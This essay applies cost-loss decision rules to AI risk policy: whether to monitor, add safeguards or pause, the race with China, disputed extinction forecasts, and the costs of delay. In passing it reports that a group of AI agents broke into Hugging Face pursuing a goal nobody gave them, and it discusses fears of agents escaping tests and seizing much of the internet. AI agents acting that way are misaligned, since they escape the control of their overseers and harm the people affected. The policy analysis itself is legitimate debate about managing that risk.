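| **The loss is 100** | 10% | 22.5% | Never |
| **Safeguards prevent only 30%** | 1% | 4.5% | 18% |
| **A pause prevents only 60%** | 1% | 2.25% | 90% |
| **A pause costs 50** | 1% | 2.25% | 13.3% |

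The threshold for a pause is the most sensitive to assumptions. Safeguards already prevent half the loss, so if a pause prevents 60% instead of 80%, it adds only 10 percentage points instead of 30, and its threshold triples. Disagreement about whether to pause is therefore mostly about how much a pause would add to what companies are doing anyway.

The row with a loss of 100 also describes a company that bears the whole cost of a pause but only a tenth of the harm from a disaster. Such a company would never choose to pause, even if its estimates were honest, which is a reason for someone else to apply the loss function to the highest-stakes decisions.

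Monitoring is worth more than the table suggests if someone acts on the results. Suppose it always reveals a real danger in time, and the company pauses only then. The average cost is 1 + 300p, or 31 when p is 10%, which is about half the cost of safeguards. If monitoring reveals the danger in time only half the time, the cost rises to 66 and safeguards are again slightly better.

A decision-maker who distrusts all probabilities could try to do without them. Jeffrey discussed a rule called minimax, which picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are losses of 1,000 for doing nothing, 901 for monitoring, 510 for safeguards and 300 for a pause, so a decision-maker using minimax would pause even if the chance of danger were one in a million. Like the one percent doctrine, minimax leaves the probability out of the decision. Jeffrey accepted that extreme caution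 is sometimes wise but noted that nobody had worked out when.

### Alarm about AI and alarm about a rival's AI

Advice to lean toward alarm means little unless it is clear which danger the adviser has in mind. "Better safe than sorry" supports both slowing down AI development for fear that a system will escape control and speeding it up for fear that China will build a more powerful one first.

President Trump has based his policy on the second fear. In a September 2026 post quoted by GZERO Media, he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and claimed that proposals to regulate AI favoured China. Companies can make the same argument about their rivals. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop developing models if it couldn't control their risks. According to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate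 the industry.

The three-response example can include a rival country. Suppose a country that pauses alone raises the chance of losing its lead by 10 percentage points, and losing the lead would cost 500. That adds 50 to the cost of a pause and raises the threshold for pausing from 30% to 47%. Suppose also that half the danger comes from the rival's systems, which the first country's safeguards and pause don't affect. Both measures are then half as effective, and the threshold rises to 93%. If both countries pause, the threshold returns to 30%.

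These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about the danger of AI can disagree about acting alone. They also show how overestimating the threat from a rival can lead a government to do too little about the danger from AI. If the true increase in the chance of losing the lead is 3.3 points instead of 10, and all the danger comes from the country's own systems, the threshold for pausing is only about 36%. A government that believed the 10-point figure and put the danger at 40% would carry on when it should have paused.

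The missile gap shows how such estimates can go wrong, and AI capabilities may be harder to measure than missile numbers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that AI advances are fairly easy to fake and that other countries may spend heavily trying to copy abilities that don't exist. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but its size may reveal as little about what its models can do as factory floor space did about the number of Soviet bombers. In 2022 the Bulletin saw no reason to panic about an "AI gap", because the United States and its allies led in computer chips, important research and talent. That evidence is now too old to settle today's policy.

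Opinions still varied in 2026. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought China was so far behind that the West would keep its lead even if America slowed down. GZERO Media pointed out that China was pressing ahead with models that anyone can download and run, and that no developer can later switch off. A leader needs separate estimates of the two dangers, preferably from people whose funding doesn't depend on either.

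### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI do what its developers intend, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

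Hubinger was speaking for himself. He also said that current models posed a low risk and that he worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. In its August assessment, Anthropic had described the risk of its models causing a catastrophe as low, though with less confidence than before.

His number changed as others repeated it. A summary attached to the Korea Times article gave it as Anthropic's estimate. The Irish Times shortened the period, reporting a chance of more than 10% by 2030. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030, so the shorter period made the threat look larger than he had estimated, whether or not anyone intended that.

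Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on ordinary forecasting questions, have given far lower figures. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in summer 2022, they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1%. Experts in the field were much more worried. Hubinger's figure is at least 26 times the superforecasters' extinction figure and covers a much shorter period. If each risk is spread evenly over its period, his annual figure is more than 200 times theirs.

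There are reasons to doubt both numbers. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT appeared and earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years. Hubinger knows far more about the newest models but has no published record on questions like this, and people who join a company to prevent a disaster probably already thought it likely. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that both groups might be wrong. He wanted people to at least state their starting points.

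The forecasts may also be estimates of different things. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of disaster is 10% if nobody slows down and 2% if governments do, and she is 75% sure that they will. Her overall forecast is 4%. A minister with a 5% threshold for acting might decide against slowing down, although the forecast was below 5% only because the forecaster expected governments to slow down. Ministers need to know the chance of disaster under each policy.

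Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the odds of an AI catastrophe depend on how carefully people build AI, and aren't fixed like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The cost-loss rule doesn't assume fixed odds either, since it includes an action's effectiveness, which is how much of the danger the action removes.

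### Amodei's call to slow down

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown a group of agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

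Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei didn't ask anyone to stop training models, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But he proposed a legal speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely.

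Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI never meant to release.

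Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and keep an American monopoly. Trump also rejected slowing down. A pause would have been much more worthwhile if the two countries had agreed to it, but each government's suspicion of the other made agreement less likely.

Evaluators are a form of monitoring, so the case for them doesn't depend on Hubinger's number. The superforecasters' 0.38% is roughly 0.005% a year, and if each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, the expected loss is about $390 billion a year. If evaluators cost the industry $1 billion a year, they would be worth the money if they reduced that risk by one part in 400. Limits on speed need a stronger case, and most of the criticism of Amodei was about those limits.

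### Do extreme stakes swamp the probability?

*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, objects that almost any cost seems tolerable once human extinction enters a calculation. An outcome's severity is little evidence of its likelihood, and the article calls for analysts to judge capability, likelihood and consequences separately.

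Even a small chance of extinction can justify spending very large sums, but the size of that chance still matters. At $1 million a life, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, so a 0.38% chance of it is an expected loss of $30 trillion. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, the expected loss would be $30 billion, and a measure costing $1 trillion could not be worth it even if it worked perfectly. The probability stops mattering only when the loss is infinite or when people keep raising their estimate of the loss, for instance by counting ever more future generations. Anyone who presents such a calculation should say which lives it counts.

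Homeland Security Newswire presents the Manhattan Project as a model of discipline. In 1942 some of its scientists asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it released it, and the first test went ahead three years later. Rudner used the same case in 1953. He wondered how sure the physicists had needed to be that no runaway reaction would occur, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

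The physicists asked for evidence that the test was safe and had it before they went ahead, so the example doesn't quite support the critic's demand for stronger evidence from people who raise the alarm. AI developers who followed the same standard would have to show that a system couldn't escape control before they built it. They have no equation that could settle this, so the standard might forbid almost everything. It is fairer to ask both sides for evidence and base the size of the response on how likely the threat is.

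GZERO Media expects AI to cause crises, through hackers or misbehaving agents, but not to end civilisation, and it finds the accounts of how AI would kill everyone vague. That vagueness is a good reason to lower the estimate for extinction, because a story with missing steps is less likely than it sounds. Lowering the estimate changes policy less than one might expect, because smaller disasters can also justify safeguards. If a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) could do $300 billion of damage, and safeguards costing $10 billion would prevent half of it, they are worthwhile when the probability of the attack is above 6.7%. Amodei gave no probability for his botnet, so readers can't tell whether he thinks it is above that threshold. GZERO Media itself wants an international body to supervise AI, somewhat as central banks supervise finance.

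### Are the numbers only guesses?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, argues that forecasts of extinction lack a reference class, a set of similar past cases from which to calculate a rate. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no earlier superintelligences from which to estimate the risk of extinction. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that little evidence supports the estimates and points out that policymakers can use other tools for handling uncertainty.

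The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by people's wishes. In her book *Prophecy* she writes that AI forecasts are "all over the place because we are clueless", though she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. If she is right about the superforecasters, some guesses are better than others, and a poor estimate can still carry a little information.

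A decision-maker who refuses to put a number on the probability still makes a judgment about it. If she carries on as before, she has in effect judged it to be below her threshold, and if she pauses, above it. But she may not need a precise estimate. In the three-response example, safeguards are best at both 4% and 20%, so she only needs to decide whether the probability is clearly below 2.25% or clearly above 30%. If her guesses range from 0.01% to 50%, the rule can't help much, and she would do better to spend money on finding out more.

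Véliz also thinks frightening forecasts do harm, because scared people freeze or hand power to those who promise to protect them. She adds that the people who run AI companies are gambling with other people's lives more than their own. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public.

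Some critics go further and call the warnings marketing. A company about to sell shares gains by seeming to own something immensely powerful, but it also gains by seeming safe, and Coxon said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. So the financial motive doesn't show which way the estimates are biased, or that they are wrong. An alarmed expert may also be sincere but mistaken, as many Air Force officers probably were about Soviet missiles.

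The outcome won't be a fair test of Hubinger's estimate. If the disaster happens, nobody will survive to credit him. But even if he is right that the chance is 10%, there is a 90% chance that it won't have happened by 2036. People may then say he was wrong, and his colleagues may find it harder to get a hearing for their next warning.

### What a delay would cost

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, delaying AI will lead to preventable deaths, and a loss function has to include them. About 60 million people die each year. If a year's delay postponed advances that would have saved a tenth of them, and also reduced output by $1 trillion, the total loss would be $7 trillion, valuing each life at $1 million.

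With an extinction risk of 0.38%, the expected loss is $30 trillion, so the delay would have to remove about 23% of the risk to be worthwhile. With a risk of 10%, removing less than 1% of it would be enough. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the danger if developers used it well. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. The benefit of a delay therefore depends on when it comes, and a year without that research might remove no risk.

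*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of killing everyone. Another year of AI is worth it as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts from a value of about six times, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people grow richer, their lives become worth more to them relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should stop using it.

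How long society should use AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal, so people who accept the same facts about AI can reach different answers. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. If the benefit of extra money fades faster, in a way many economists find equally plausible, society should stop after about four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is around 4%.

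Jones found that people should tolerate more risk if AI also helps them live longer, because extra money matters less and less to someone who is already rich, while an extra year of life doesn't lose value in the same way. This is the strongest part of Amodei's case against stopping altogether. However, the model is little help in judging a short delay, because it holds the annual risk fixed, and Amodei argues that time spent on safety would lower that risk.

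In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considered how much would be worth spending to reduce the danger. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they judge safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. He found that the benefits to people alive today could justify spending at least 1% of national output a year, which answers the complaint that such sums depend on imaginary descendants. But the finding assumes that the spending would work, and nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes.

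### Acting before the evidence is complete

Waiting for better evidence carries its own risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with the support of over 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, and governments that wait may find that the damage has already happened. The laboratory trial with 153 novices illustrates how evidence lags behind AI, since its volunteers used models from mid-2025 and developers had released more capable ones by the time the results came out.

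The dilemma is a reason to act early when the action imposes little burden and is easy to reverse. A law that requires companies to report incidents can start producing evidence within weeks, and a later government can repeal it. A treaty that bans a whole line of research would be harder to undo, so it should require a higher probability of catastrophe.

Acting late also carries the risk that a serious AI accident will give power to whichever group has a drastic plan ready, even if the plan has little to do with the accident. That group might want to stop AI development or to race ahead of China. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the September 11 attacks similarly strengthened officials who already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, though Iraq had played no part in the attacks.

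One commenter on the post called for investment in clear plans for governing AI after such a shock. A useful plan would specify what happens if agents break out of a test again, who can order the work to stop, and what the developer must show before work restarts. It would also include a criterion for when a government should relax its rules, which the 1976 swine flu campaign lacked.
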